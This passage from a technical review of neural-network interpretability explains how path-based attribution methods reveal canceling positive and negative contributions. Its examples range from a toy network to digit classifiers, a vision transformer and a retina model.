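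In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) look for smaller circuits that each represent a single concept within an image. For one example image, they found 20 such circuits in a ResNet50 by connecting units according to how sensitive they are to one another. These circuits give a finer description than one circuit per category, but sensitivity between pairs of units does not show how the effects combine along a whole route.

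### Contributions of whole paths

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, measure these combined effects. A path is a chain that starts at an input and passes through one unit in each layer to the output. They start from a baseline such as a black image, change it gradually into the actual image, and add up how much each path changes the output along the way:

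$$C_p = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A_L}{\partial A_{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial A_1}{\partial A_0}\, \frac{\partial A_0}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

A_0 is the value of the path's input, A_1 to A_{L−1} are the activations of its units, and A_L is the output. The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The contributions of all paths add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. A unit's contribution is the sum of the contributions of the paths that pass through it.

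One of their examples is a tiny network that computes d = a + b − ab. If a unit c computes the product ab and d subtracts it, then inputs of a = 1 and b = 2 give an output of 1. With a baseline of zero, the contributions are:

| Path | Contribution |
|---|---|
| From a directly to d | 1 |
| From a through c to d | −1 |
| From b directly to d | 2 |
| From b through c to d | −1 |

The contributions along a's two paths cancel, so its total contribution is zero. A researcher who measured only that total might ignore a, yet setting a to zero would raise the output from 1 to 2. The Shapley value of a is also zero, because a adds 1 when restored before b and subtracts 1 when restored after it. Measuring each path separately shows the two opposing effects, which both averages hide.

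Liu and colleagues found a similar case in a network with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained on handwritten digits. They picked a unit in the first layer that was often active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". The unit has 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths to that score. Many had substantial effects, but the positive and negative contributions almost canceled. This held for black, gray, white and average images as the baseline, although the unit's small net contribution varied.

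Some cancellation is unavoidable when researchers divide a total into smaller parts. If the 16,384 contributions had random signs, they would largely cancel even without a learned balancing mechanism. Repeating the measurements on an untrained network would help show how much of the cancellation comes from training. The researchers chose this unit because its activation and contribution were poorly related, so this example doesn't show how common such units are.

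They report that the fraction of paths needed to describe the unit's effects is about 100 times smaller than the fraction of downstream units needed. But there are 64 times as many paths as downstream units (16,384 compared with 256), so the two descriptions are about equally long in absolute numbers. Finding the strongest paths is still an achievement in larger networks, which have too many paths to check individually. Their search method calculates an upper limit on what each partial path can contribute and follows the most promising ones first. It worked on a 12-layer network with about 10²⁸ paths.

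Liu and colleagues also applied the method to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Each block of this network has 12 attention heads, which move information between parts of the image. Information can pass through one of these heads or bypass them all. For images of pill bottles, paths that went through a head in both of two chosen blocks contributed little overall. That small total again combined positive and negative effects. Some patterns of effects changed sign between images, so a head can support the answer "pill bottle" in one photograph and oppose it in another. The researchers do not claim to know what these patterns mean, so the interactions identified by the method still need an explanation.

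Liu and colleagues' most detailed example is a three-layer network that predicts how cells in a mouse's retina respond to natural movies. For one cell, they divided the prediction among 256 paths, one for each pair of filters across the two hidden layers. The strongest inhibitory paths led to the same second-layer filters as the strongest excitatory ones and became active when excitation peaked. Liu and colleagues infer that inhibition shapes the burst of firing rather than just holding the cell back constantly. At one such peak, three paths together closely matched the light pattern that the model cell was sensitive to (r = 0.95). The model matched the real cell much less closely, with a correlation of only 0.57 between predicted and actual firing rates.
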